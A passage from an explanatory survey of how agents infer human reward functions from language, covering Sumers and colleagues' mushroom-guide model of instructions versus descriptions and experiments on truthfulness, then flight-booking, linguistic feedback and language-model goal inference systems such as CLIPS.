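The 2022 papers replace the coloured shapes with mushrooms. A guide knows how good each kind is and advises a tourist who does not. They stand at a patch of three mushrooms, and the guide may say one thing. The tourist then picks one mushroom, and may go on alone to other patches that the guide hasn't seen. Each patch is a state and each pick is an action. The tourist's pick doesn't affect which patch comes next, so the tourist doesn't have to plan ahead. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit.

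As before, the value of a mushroom is a weighted sum of its features, with true weights w. The present utility of an utterance u is the true reward the guide expects from the tourist's choice in the patch s before them:

U_present(u | s, w) = Σ P(tourist picks a | u, s) × R(a, w),

where the sum runs over the mushrooms a in the patch and R(a, w) is the value of each. The future utility is the average of the same quantity over all the patches the tourist might meet later, weighted by their probabilities:

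U_future(u | w) = Σ P(s′) × U_present(u | s′, w).

The horizon H is the number of decisions the guide expects the tourist to make after hearing her. One of them is in the present patch and the other H − 1 are in unknown ones, so the average utility per decision is

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future.

The guide chooses her words by the softmax rule, with probability proportional to exp(β U). If H is 1 she is supervising a single choice, and as H grows the tourist becomes more independent and the present patch matters less. (The workshop paper leaves out the division by H. This doesn't change which utterance is best, but with the same β it makes a guide with a long horizon choose the best one more reliably.)

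When H = 1, this is the likelihood from inverse reward design, with the utterance replacing the proxy reward and the patch replacing the training environment. The future term is new, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' designer optimises for one environment that she knows, while the guide also considers patches she has never seen.

### Instructions and descriptions

The guide can predict the tourist's behaviour only if she knows how a literal listener would respond. Sumers and colleagues define this response for two kinds of utterance.

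An instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", names an action. The literal listener takes that mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks one at random.

A description gives the weight of one feature, such as "spotted is +2". The literal listener keeps every set of weights that agrees with it. He starts out thinking all weights from −2 to +2 are equally likely for each feature, so he expects the features the speaker didn't mention to be worth zero on average. He then chooses among the mushrooms by applying the softmax rule to their expected values. He therefore behaves as if she had given him a proxy reward with a single weight.

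Jeon and colleagues treat an utterance as standing for every trajectory consistent with it. This suits instructions better than descriptions, because a description such as "spotted is +2" doesn't rule out any pick and only makes some look more attractive.

The model now has two rationality parameters, one for the guide and one for the listener she imagines. Estimating both from her words is hard because an odd choice may mean either that she chose carelessly or that she expected a careless listener. Sumers and colleagues therefore fix the listener's β at 3 throughout and vary only the guide's.

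### A patch of mushrooms

A mushroom's color is worth +2 if green, 0 if red and −2 if blue. Its cap is worth +1 if spotted, 0 if solid and −1 if striped. The three colors and three cap patterns make nine kinds of mushroom.

| | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The patch in front of the guide holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). Each later patch is equally likely to hold any of the 84 possible sets of three different kinds of mushroom.

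If she says "take the spotted red one", the tourist takes it, so the present utility is 1. One in three later patches will contain a spotted red mushroom. In the others he picks at random among the remaining eight kinds, whose average value is −1/8. The future utility is therefore 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/8) = 0.25.

If she says "spotted is +2", the tourist expects 2 from the spotted mushroom and 0 from the other two. With β = 3 he picks the spotted one with probability exp(6) / (exp(6) + 2), or 99.5%, and the present utility is about 0.99. Across all possible patches, he picks a spotted mushroom only 76% of the time, mainly because some patches have none. Spotted mushrooms are worth 1 on average and the rest −0.5, so the future utility is 0.76 − (0.24 × 0.5) = 0.64.

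"Green is +2" doesn't help the tourist in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist picks at random and gets −0.67 on average. It helps more in future patches, because colour affects a mushroom's value more than texture does in this world. About 76% of possible patches contain a green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. In the other 24%, the tourist picks at random among mushrooms worth −1 on average, so the future utility is (0.76 × 2) − (0.24 × 1) = 1.28.

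| Utterance | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +2" | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.73 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | **0.79** |

Of the three, the instruction is best when H is 1, the description of spots when H is 2, and the description of green when H is 4. If the guide can say anything in the model's vocabulary, "Blue is −2" is best when H is 3 or 4, because it steers the tourist away from the worst mushroom in the patch and is also useful later (0.50 now, 0.96 in future). The description of green is then best from 5 onward. The simulated guide in *How to talk so AI will learn* goes through the same sequence, from the spotted red mushroom to blue to green.

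Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation for all 84 starting patches and horizons from 1 to 10. A guide who could give only instructions achieved the best possible average, 1.75, when the horizon was 1. At longer horizons, descriptions did better. In the workshop version, a guide who could use both gave only descriptions when the horizon was above 2.

Instructions have only a slight advantage in the table, 1.00 against 0.99, because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms. With more mushrooms, one feature often isn't enough, but the guide can always name the best one with an instruction. The advantage of instructions therefore grows with the number of options, so the guide keeps using them at longer horizons.

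### Why the model's guide exaggerates

Spots are worth +1, so "spotted is +2" is false, but the guide prefers it because it leads the tourist to better choices than the true statement does. If she says "spotted is +1", the tourist takes the spotted mushroom only 91% of the time and the striped blue one, which is worth −3, 4.5% of the time. The present utility is then 0.77, compared with 0.99 for "spotted is +2".

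The speaker in the apples example could never do this, because a false statement would lead the literal listener to give the truth a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A speaker who maximises reward has no such constraint. She uses the number to get the tourist to pay attention to spots.

Exaggerating helps her only because the tourist doesn't always take the mushroom that looks best to him. If he did, "+1" and "+2" would both lead him to the spotted one, and she would gain nothing in this patch by lying.

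A longer horizon makes the guide more truthful in the simulations, but it does not give her a reason to value truth. "Spotted is +2" also has a higher future utility than "spotted is +1" (0.64 against 0.56). With a long horizon she switches to "green is +2", which happens to be true and also uses the highest value the vocabulary allows. The model predicts that she would slightly prefer "green is +3" if she could say it.

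Sumers and colleagues tested the model and found that real speakers mostly chose true descriptions. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that people trade truth off against usefulness, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*.

### What words add to numbers

Sumers and colleagues name two advantages of language over numerical reward functions. The first is that anyone can use it. Engineers write reward functions to train an agent in advance, whereas a person with no technical knowledge can tell a robot what to do, or what matters, while it works. Their model doesn't yet allow this, because its guide can use only nine instructions and 30 descriptions whose meanings the listener already knows.

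The second advantage is that words can refer to things that aren't there. The guide can talk about green mushrooms even when the patch in front of them has none, or warn of a rare poisonous kind that would be dangerous for the tourist to learn about by experience.

A numerical reward can also include a weight for something absent, but Rob had no reason to believe Alice's lava weight because her training map had no lava. If he assumed that she was also thinking about places she couldn't see, the weight would be evidence, because it would affect how well he does there. So the future term in the speaker's utility is what lets an agent learn about absent things, and a designer's numbers could in principle be treated the same way. In either case, Alice still has to think of lava before she can mention it.

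### What the pragmatic listener learns

The pragmatic listener reverses the model of the guide. If he knows her horizon, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) × P(w).

He can use an instruction to learn about the weights that would make it a good one to give, and a description to learn about features the guide did not mention. He then picks mushrooms according to his new beliefs, as the literal listener does.

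A simpler version of the example shows how much depends on H. The tourist already knows every weight except green's, which he thinks is equally likely to be +2 or 0. Its true value is +2. The patch is the same as before, and the guide chooses among the three utterances in the table with β = 10, the value Sumers and colleagues use in their simulations.

If the tourist assumes that H is 1, he can't learn anything about the value of green from what the guide says. The patch has no green mushrooms, so the value of green doesn't affect the present utility of any utterance. He learns nothing about it even from "green is +2", although a guide with a horizon of 1 would almost never say that.

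If he assumes that H is 4, he can treat her silence about green as evidence. A guide who expected him to visit three more patches would say "take the spotted red one" only 2% of the time if green were worth +2, and 16% of the time if it were worth nothing. Hearing the instruction therefore lowers his probability that green is valuable from 50% to 10%. That conclusion is sensible if she was thinking about the later patches, but if she was thinking only about this one, it leads him to pass up the best mushrooms in the forest.

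The workshop paper measures this harm by simulation. When the listener knew the guide's horizon, pragmatic inference improved his future rewards. It helped most when her horizon was short, because she was not trying to be generally informative. Sumers and colleagues then kept the guide's horizon at 1 and let the listener assume longer ones. He overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener who made no inference about her. They ran this test because earlier work had warned against assuming that a person is trying to teach when they aren't.

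In the full simulations, a pragmatic listener who hears "green is +2" also concludes that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2, since the guide would have had more reason to mention such a texture. An agent that assumed Alice had every possible terrain in mind could likewise make the dangerous mistake of taking her silence about lava as a sign that lava hardly matters. Inverse reward design avoids this mistake by using only the environment she considered as evidence.

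### Inferring the horizon as well

A listener could play safe by always assuming that H is 1, but he would then learn nothing general from a guide who meant to teach him. Sumers and colleagues instead let him treat the horizon as unknown. He gives each possible horizon a prior probability and adds up the results:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w),

where the sum runs over the horizons. This works because the kind of utterance is itself a clue. Guides with short horizons tend to give instructions, and guides with long ones tend to give descriptions.

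In the reduced example, suppose the tourist thinks the horizon H is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The second column below shows the probability he assigns to a horizon of 1 after hearing each utterance. The other columns show the probability he assigns to green being worth +2, depending on what he assumes about the horizon.

| Utterance | H is 1 | Green is +2, assuming H = 1 | Green is +2, assuming H = 4 | Green is +2, H unknown |
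|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 85% | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| "Spotted is +2" | 45% | 50% | 29% | 38% |
| "Green is +2" | almost 0 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

He infers from the instruction that she was probably thinking only about this patch, so he hardly changes his mind about green. Saying "green is +2" would be pointless if only this patch mattered, so he infers from it that she was thinking ahead, and he believes her.

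In the full simulations, the listener started out considering horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 equally likely. He drew more cautious conclusions than a listener who knew the horizon, but he reliably did better than the literal listener and avoided the losses of assuming too long a horizon. *How to talk so AI will learn* compares his beliefs after an instruction and a description that both point to the spotted red mushroom. He thinks the guide's horizon is probably short after the instruction, but longer after the description, which also leads him to conclude that spots in particular are valuable.

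This remedy addresses uncertainty about how far ahead the guide was looking. The listener still assumes he knows which utterances she considered, how she expects a literal listener to react, and which later patches she thinks he may meet. If she didn't foresee something in those patches, as Alice didn't foresee lava, he will still infer too much from her silence.

The listener also infers less from the speaker's numbers than he could, because the speaker in the model says whatever is useful, whether or not it is true. After hearing "spotted is +1", he still thinks it quite possible that spots are worth +2. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model, which would let him infer more from the same words whenever the speaker is honest.

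## Do people choose their words as the model predicts?

The speaker model predicts that a guide will name a mushroom when the tourist has one choice to make, describe features when he has several, and exaggerate whenever a bigger number would steer him better. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues put people in the role of the guide. Participants switched from instructions to descriptions much as predicted, but they hardly ever exaggerated. The lack of exaggeration made the pragmatic listener worse at interpreting descriptions.

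### The mushroom guides

The researchers recruited 119 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to act as guides. Each guide learned what every colour and pattern was worth, took a quiz on it and then advised 28 tourists. For each tourist, the screen showed one patch of three mushrooms and an itinerary with zero, one or three further patches that the guide couldn't see, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4 patches. The guide used drop-down menus either to tell the tourist which mushroom to take or to teach him the value of one feature.

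The menus offered all nine instructions but only 16 of the model's 30 descriptions. Descriptions took more effort to choose because there were more of them, so Sumers and colleagues shortened the list by removing the value 0 and the two features worth nothing (red and solid). They also varied which features were valuable from person to person, in case people notice colours more than patterns. The guides never found out how their tourists fared. After excluding people who failed the comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 99 guides and 2,772 utterances, about a third of them for each horizon.

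The guides favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists visiting more. The change between one patch and two was large, while the change between two and four was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The guides varied a lot, though 93 of the 99 used both kinds of utterance at least once. Only 939 utterances were for tourists visiting one patch, so at least 264 of the 1,203 instructions must have gone to tourists visiting more.

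### How much the listeners learned

Sumers and colleagues gave the 2,772 utterances to simulated tourists and scored them in two ways. The first score, future reward, is the average value of the mushroom a tourist would pick in a later patch using only the guide's words. For the second, regret, the tourist also learned from experience over 25 picks, and the score is the total value lost compared with always picking the best mushroom.

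| Listener | Future reward per pick | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A tourist who picked at random would average 0, and one who knew all the weights would average 1.75. After a single utterance, the literal listener scored almost half of that maximum, and the best pragmatic listener scored slightly more than half. The researchers set the guide's β to 3 after trying every whole number from 1 to 10 on these same utterances, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' scores. But this can't explain their whole advantage, since the listeners who knew or inferred the horizon scored at least 0.85 at every value of β.

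A listener who had to infer the horizon did better than one who knew it. The difference was only 0.011, but it was statistically significant, and Sumers and colleagues attribute it to people not following the theory perfectly. Suppose a guide says "green is +2" to a tourist who is visiting only one patch, which has no green mushrooms. A listener who knows that the horizon is 1 has to treat this as a mistake and learns nothing about green. A listener who infers the horizon concludes that the guide was thinking beyond that patch, and so believes that green is worth +2.

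The scores at other values of β fit this explanation. With β = 1, the listener expects frequent slips, and knowing the horizon worked better than inferring it (0.87 against 0.85). With β at 3 or above, he expects guides to stick closely to the itinerary, and inferring the horizon worked better by 0.01 or 0.02.

A listener who always assumed a horizon of 4 did clearly better than the literal listener, unlike the overgeneralising listener in the earlier simulations. But the guides in those simulations all had a horizon of 1, while two thirds of the human guides' utterances were for tourists with more than one patch to visit.

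### Why the order changes for regret

In the regret test, the tourists learned by Thompson sampling. Before each pick, each tourist drew one set of weights at random from his current beliefs and took the mushroom that was best under those weights. He then saw a noisy version of its reward and updated his beliefs. The guide's advice changed which weights he was likely to draw.

Most of the reduction in regret came from having any advice at all. Taking the advice literally reduced regret by 1.91, and the best pragmatic listener, who knew the horizon, reduced it by a further 0.81. This listener did slightly better than the one who inferred the horizon (p = 0.03). Sumers and colleagues think this is probably because inferring the horizon leaves the listener more uncertain about the weights.

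This would explain why the order changed. The future-reward score is calculated for a tourist who acts on his average weights, so the spread of his beliefs doesn't affect what he does, just as it didn't affect Rob when he planned by expected reward. A tourist who uses Thompson sampling acts on weights drawn at random from his beliefs, so the more uncertain he is, the more often he acts on weights that are far from the truth.

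The literal listener was also at a disadvantage in this test. If the guide had given an instruction, he took the named mushroom whenever he saw it, whatever he had learned since. But 57% of the instructions named something other than the best of the nine kinds. A tourist told to take the solid green mushroom kept taking it even when a spotted green one was beside it and he had good reason to think the spotted one was worth more. The researchers acknowledge that a more flexible way of following instructions would avoid this, so part of the pragmatic listeners' advantage in regret is due to the literal listener's rigid rule.

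### Instructions and descriptions

The overall gain in future reward came from the instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the listener who inferred the horizon beat the literal listener by an average of 0.42 per pick, but did slightly worse on the 1,569 descriptions, by 0.07. Both differences were statistically significant.

The gain comes from inferring what the guide likes, as the patch from the previous section shows. A literal listener who hears "Take the spotted red one" gets only 0.25 per later pick, because he picks at random whenever that mushroom is missing. If he infers that the guide likes spots and acts as if she had said "spotted is +2", he gets 0.64.

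However, beating a listener who learns nothing general from an instruction is a low bar. A crude rule, such as favouring any mushroom that shares a feature with the one the guide named, might also do it. The result is good evidence that instructions contain information about rewards, but weaker evidence that an agent needs a detailed model of the speaker to extract it.

The loss on descriptions comes from the model's assumption that guides say whatever is useful, true or not. Suppose a tourist in the same patch thinks spots are equally likely to be worth +1 or +2, and the guide, who has a horizon of 1 and a β of 3, can name either number. If spots are worth +1, the model predicts that she will say "+1" only 34% of the time, because "+2" leads him to better choices. If they are worth +2, it predicts that she will still say "+1" 29% of the time. When he hears "spotted is +1", he is therefore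 only 54% sure that it is true. A literal listener would have believed her, and rightly, because the human guides almost always gave true values.

So the experiment supports interpreting instructions pragmatically, but it doesn't support interpreting descriptions that way with this speaker model. An agent that interpreted the instructions pragmatically and the descriptions literally would have earned an average future reward of about 0.98, higher than any listener in the table. Sumers and colleagues would instead build people's truthfulness into the speaker model.

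### Why did the guides tell the truth?

Some features of the experiment may have discouraged exaggeration. The guides earned 4 dollars for completing it, however well their tourists did. Exaggerating helps only if tourists sometimes fail to take the mushroom that looks best to them, and the guides got no feedback, so they never saw this happen. The button for giving a description was labelled "Teach Them", which may have suggested to the guides that their descriptions should be accurate.

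The attention checks are a less likely explanation. They required guides to give true values, choosing only between −1 and +1. But the true value was also the one that led the tourist to a good mushroom, so a guide who cared only about being useful would have passed.

Guides who gave the true number nearly every time must either have valued truth for its own sake or have believed that it works better. A guide who thought "+1" and "+2" would work equally well, and who cared about nothing else, would have chosen between them at random. People do seem to believe that truth works better. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) report in *Why Don't People Lie More?* that people wrongly expect truth to be more persuasive than falsehood. But their work is about persuasion, which the mushroom guides did not need because the tourists believed whatever they were told.

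### Weighing truth against usefulness

Sumers and colleagues addressed the question directly in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023). Their speaker has two goals, which she combines in a weighted average:

U(u) = λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth.

Usefulness is the reward the speaker expects the listener to get from his choice in the current patch. Truth is +1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 is the reward-maximiser of the earlier model. The speaker still chooses her utterance by the softmax rule.

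They tested this with two more mushroom experiments. In one, people chose freely among all 30 descriptions. In the other, which Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) describe in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, each person saw a patch and a ready-made utterance, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. The researchers chose cases in which truth and usefulness conflict. For instance, "Red is +1" is false but steers the tourist away from a blue mushroom, while "Spotted is +1" is true but does harm if the only spotted mushroom in the patch is blue.

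The instructions stressed truth for some participants, stressed usefulness for others, and were neutral for the rest. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a restatement of the model in a code library, lists the λ values that best fit each group.

| Instructions | Free choice | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stressed usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

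None of the groups cared about only one goal. In the second experiment, people traded the goals off gradually and did not put either strictly first. With neutral instructions, they were more willing to make a false statement the more it would help the tourist. This counts against the idea that people tell the truth only because they think it always works better.

This may be consistent with the guides of 2022 hardly ever saying anything false, since they could nearly always say something true instead. In the patch with the spotted red mushroom, saying "spotted is +2" instead of "+1" raises the tourist's expected reward by only 0.21, while the truth score falls by 2. By the formula, the guide should exaggerate only if λ is above 0.90. Suppose instead that she can only say "red is +1", which is false, or stay silent. Speaking raises the tourist's expected reward by 1.08, because otherwise he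 picks at random. If silence scores zero for truth, she should speak whenever λ is above 0.48. The same person could therefore tell a helpful lie only when she has no true alternative.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that true and useful descriptions are usually available. They gave the free-choice task to language models released in 2023. All of the statements from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were true, and about nine in ten helped the tourist.

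Adding truth to the model greatly changes what a listener can infer. In the earlier example, the tourist who heard "spotted is +1" was 54% sure it was true. If he assumes the guide's λ is 0.55, the figure for neutral instructions in the free-choice experiment, he becomes 96% sure. He can still use her choice of feature as evidence about the features she didn't mention.

An agent would need to know λ, but the fitted values changed with the instructions, and even with neutral instructions they differed between the two tasks. They also depend on the scale of the mushroom rewards, since the formula values a true statement the same as one point of mushroom reward. An agent could infer λ along with the reward, as it does with the horizon, but it would then be uncertain about one more thing.

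People may also have preferences that neither goal covers. Linglib includes an optional penalty for negative statements, based on choices in the first experiment that the main model doesn't explain. If people avoid saying "blue is −2" only because it is negative, a listener who doesn't allow for this will take their silence as evidence that blue mushrooms aren't so bad.

### What the experiments leave out

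In the 2022 experiment, guides chose from 25 utterances whose meanings the researchers had fixed. The researchers also told them how tourists would respond, including that tourists pick at random if the mushroom they are told to take is missing. The model's literal listener behaves the same way, so the experiment tests how people talk to such a listener but not whether they normally expect one. Someone who tells a friend to take the spotted red mushroom may well expect him to realise that spots are good. She might then give instructions even when he has a long trip ahead, and an agent that took her instructions as a sign of a short horizon would learn too little from them.

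Each tourist also heard just one utterance and couldn't ask a question. The guides advised only on single picks, so they never had to explain a plan or the order of its steps. All the tourists were simulated, so the scores measure how well the algorithms interpret people, not how well people interpret one another.

The researchers also decided what the mushrooms were worth, and the guides could look up every value at any time. The researchers could therefore score the listeners against a known true reward. But people rarely know their own preferences as a table of numbers, and they can overlook things that matter to them. The mushroom guides couldn't make Alice's mistake with the lava, because every later patch contained the same kinds of mushroom as the table.

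## Can an agent infer rewards from free-form sentences?

The mushroom guides picked their words from a menu, but people talking to an assistant can use whatever words they like. A single sentence can both name an action and hint at the reason for it. When Alice tells a booking program "I'd like the JetBlue flight", she picks a flight and suggests that she cares about the airline. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a listener model that learns from both the action and the hint.

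### Why say "the JetBlue flight"?

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the expensive one. A program that considered only which flight Alice wanted couldn't tell whether she likes JetBlue or expensive flights. Her wording helps, because she mentioned JetBlue when she could have said "the expensive flight."

Lin and colleagues model the speaker as a mixture. With probability α she speaks only to get the right flight today, and with probability 1 − α she describes what she likes in general:

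P(u | w, M) = α P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w).

Here u is the utterance, w stands for her true weights and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action rests on the assumption that she finds the flight that suits her best and chooses words that would lead a listener to it. P_reward does not depend on the flights on offer. A high α has much the same effect as a short horizon in the mushroom model.

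In a small version of the problem, the program offers an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. Alice likes JetBlue, expensive flights or cheap flights, and the program considers these equally likely. She can say "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" or "the cheap flight". If she wants the JetBlue flight and is thinking only of today, "JetBlue" and "expensive" work equally well, so she uses each half the time. If she is describing her tastes, she names what she likes 80% of the time and uses each of the other phrases 10% of the time. She says "the JetBlue flight", and the program concludes:

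| Alice likes | Actions only (α = 1) | Descriptions only (α = 0) | Both (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Expensive flights | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Cheap flights | 0% | 10% | 5% |

These beliefs become the prior for the next conversation. Suppose that next time JetBlue is cheap and Delta is expensive, and Alice again says "the JetBlue flight". Using actions alone, the program now assigns a 100% probability to her liking JetBlue, because nobody with either of the other tastes would have wanted both flights. Using both sources, it assigns 93%.

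In the full system, neural networks supply these probabilities. A listener network estimates which flight a sentence refers to, and a speaker network estimates which sentence a person would use to describe their reward weights. Lin and colleagues trained both networks on sentences that people had written. They also had to choose a set of sentences the speaker could have said instead, just as inverse reward design requires choosing a set of possible proxy rewards. For this set, they used the short sentences without digits from their training data.

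Unlike the simulated mushroom guide, the describing half of this speaker includes no incentive to exaggerate, because P_reward doesn't depend on what the listener will do. P_reward also reflects how people describe their preferences, so the program doesn't need to discount an honest description as the mushroom listener did.

### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues collected the sentences by pairing Mechanical Turk workers as a user and an assistant. The user saw eight weights, hidden from the assistant, for features such as airline and price, and described the best of three flights. In each later round the pair saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the user's favourite or ask for another description. Both players lost points for a wrong guess and earned more for a right one if the assistant hadn't asked for another description, so the user had an incentive to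 teach general preferences.

The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some named one flight by its price, as in "i like the flight that is $64", and others tried to list every preference. The researchers tested their models on the 91 games with the highest scores. After each utterance, they used the model's average weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three, and counted how often that flight was the best under the true weights.

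| What the model uses | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 52.8% |
| Descriptions only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight true weights, and nothing else | 60.2% |

Guessing would score 33%. Combining the two sources was significantly better than using either alone, though it scored only 1.3 points higher than using descriptions alone. The models were tested on the games in which people had communicated best, so they may score lower with ordinary users.

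Descriptions helped most at the start, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. Choices became more useful as the game went on, because people often mention the same features again in later rounds, while each new choice of flight gives some information about all eight weights. The better source also varied by sentence. Descriptions worked better for "i would never fly with delta and american", and choices worked better for "the cheaper the better".

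The model gave both sources equal weight throughout. If it had always used the better one, it would have reached 62.9%. But it is hard to tell which source is better from a sentence such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight", which may express a preference for JetBlue or only identify a flight. The listener network was also a weak point, identifying the right flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers left out the rounds the listener got wrong, the full model's lead over descriptions alone after six utterances grew from about 2 points to 6.

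### Learning from comments

People also comment on what an agent has already done. Sumers, Ho and colleagues studied this in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) with 104 pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. The teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, then sent chat messages. About 63% of the episodes contained praise or criticism ("good job"), 34% contained descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad") and 6% contained comments on what the learner should have done ("top left would have been better").

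Their method turns each message into a sentiment score ζ and a list of features f, and assumes that

ζ = w · f + noise.

For praise, f counts the features of the objects the learner just collected. For a correction, it counts the features of the objects the learner should have collected. For a description, it marks the features the teacher named. Bayesian linear regression then updates the weights w after each message.

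A "pragmatic" version adds two rules of thumb. If a message names something without evaluating it, such as "pink circles", the program treats this as approval. It also lowers the weight of every feature the message leaves out, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. The researchers paired another 148 people with the literal version, the pragmatic version and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations. The literal version reached 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners had reached 44.3%, but they could see their scores.

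Two crude rules captured much of what the literal version missed. They suit a game in which the teacher can see every kind of object and knows its value. If Rob used the second rule, he would lower his estimate of lava's value because Alice never mentioned it, but he would do the same for the pot of gold.

### Language models inside the inference

The systems described so far needed a hand-made word list or networks trained for one task, but a large language model can estimate how likely a person is to say almost any sentence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) used one as part of a larger Bayesian inference about a person's goals.

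Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for herself and her assistant. She carries out her own part, and her instruction summarises a few steps of the plan. For each possible goal, a planner works out what she would do. The program lists the commands c that could summarise the plan, and the language model estimates how likely each command is to come out as the sentence u she said:

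P(u | plan) = Σ_c P(u | c) × P(c | plan).

CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of her movements under the plan, which it calculates with the softmax rule. The language model handles only the step from command to wording and doesn't have to plan.

In one set of problems, a person wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors. She asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS infers from her movements which gem she wants and fetches the key she needs to reach it. In another problem, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS brings both. In a simulated household, someone puts out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

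The assistant should not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. If it has stood still so far and assumes the person planned this, it will conclude that she needs no help with her goal. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what she says and does.

| Gem problems | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
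| Her words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Her movements only | 0.31 | 43% |
| Literal listener | – | 65% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% |

CLIPS's estimates of the goal also correlated at 0.93 with the average judgement of 100 people. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, was given only the last frame of each scene and is a poor guide to current models. But the language models inside CLIPS were older and weaker than GPT-4V, so CLIPS's success must come largely from the planning and Bayesian inference around them.

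Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list every goal, plan and command in advance. They can do that for four gems, but not for an open conversation.

### Goals that nobody listed

Later systems use the language model for more of the inference. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model replaces the planner. It generates plausible human actions for each candidate goal and compares them with what the person did, which avoids computing an optimal plan for every candidate. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses the model to simulate the speaker. If someone says "I'd like something sweet", the system prompts the model to role-play a person who wants cocoa and then one who wants noodles, and compares how probable the sentence is in each role.

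The candidate goals can also be sentences. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12 and later adds "no dairy". The paper's program uses a language model to propose goals, drop those that no longer fit and compare the rest in pairs. The wins and losses give each goal a score and a measure of how uncertain that score is.

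The ranking step was tested on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of candidates always included the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking a model to pick the likeliest candidate was right about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, no better than answering the question directly (37%). In this test, the models were far better at ranking goals than at thinking of the right one. Inverse reward design depends on its list of candidates in the same way.

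Other programs don't use a likelihood. Dong and colleagues, whose agents weigh the value of a question against the burden on the user, prompt the language model for the probability of each thing the user might want. After the user answers, they prompt it for updated probabilities. This works for any topic, but if the probabilities look wrong, a programmer has no explicit assumptions about the speaker to inspect, such as β or the other things she could have said.

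Language models don't necessarily update their beliefs well without extra training. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested them as assistants that recommend flights over several rounds and must learn the user's preferences from earlier choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, which describes the same work, reports that models without this training often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) defines this assistant as one that keeps a probability for each possible set of weights on departure time, duration, stops and price, and carries its beliefs over from one round to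 the next. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn such reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to write down its beliefs before recommending a film. The model writes its estimate of the user's weights and each candidate film's score under those weights, then recommends the highest-scoring film. A user who dislikes the recommendation can see which estimate led to it.

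### Asking what the user meant

Once a program has probabilities for what the user wants, it can choose questions by expected information gain, as active inverse reward design does. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies this to language models by treating each question as an experiment on the user's unknown preferences. *BALAR* (2026) keeps asking until its confidence is high enough to answer. For example, it can ask a patient with a headache about symptoms in everyday words and work out the medical possibilities itself.

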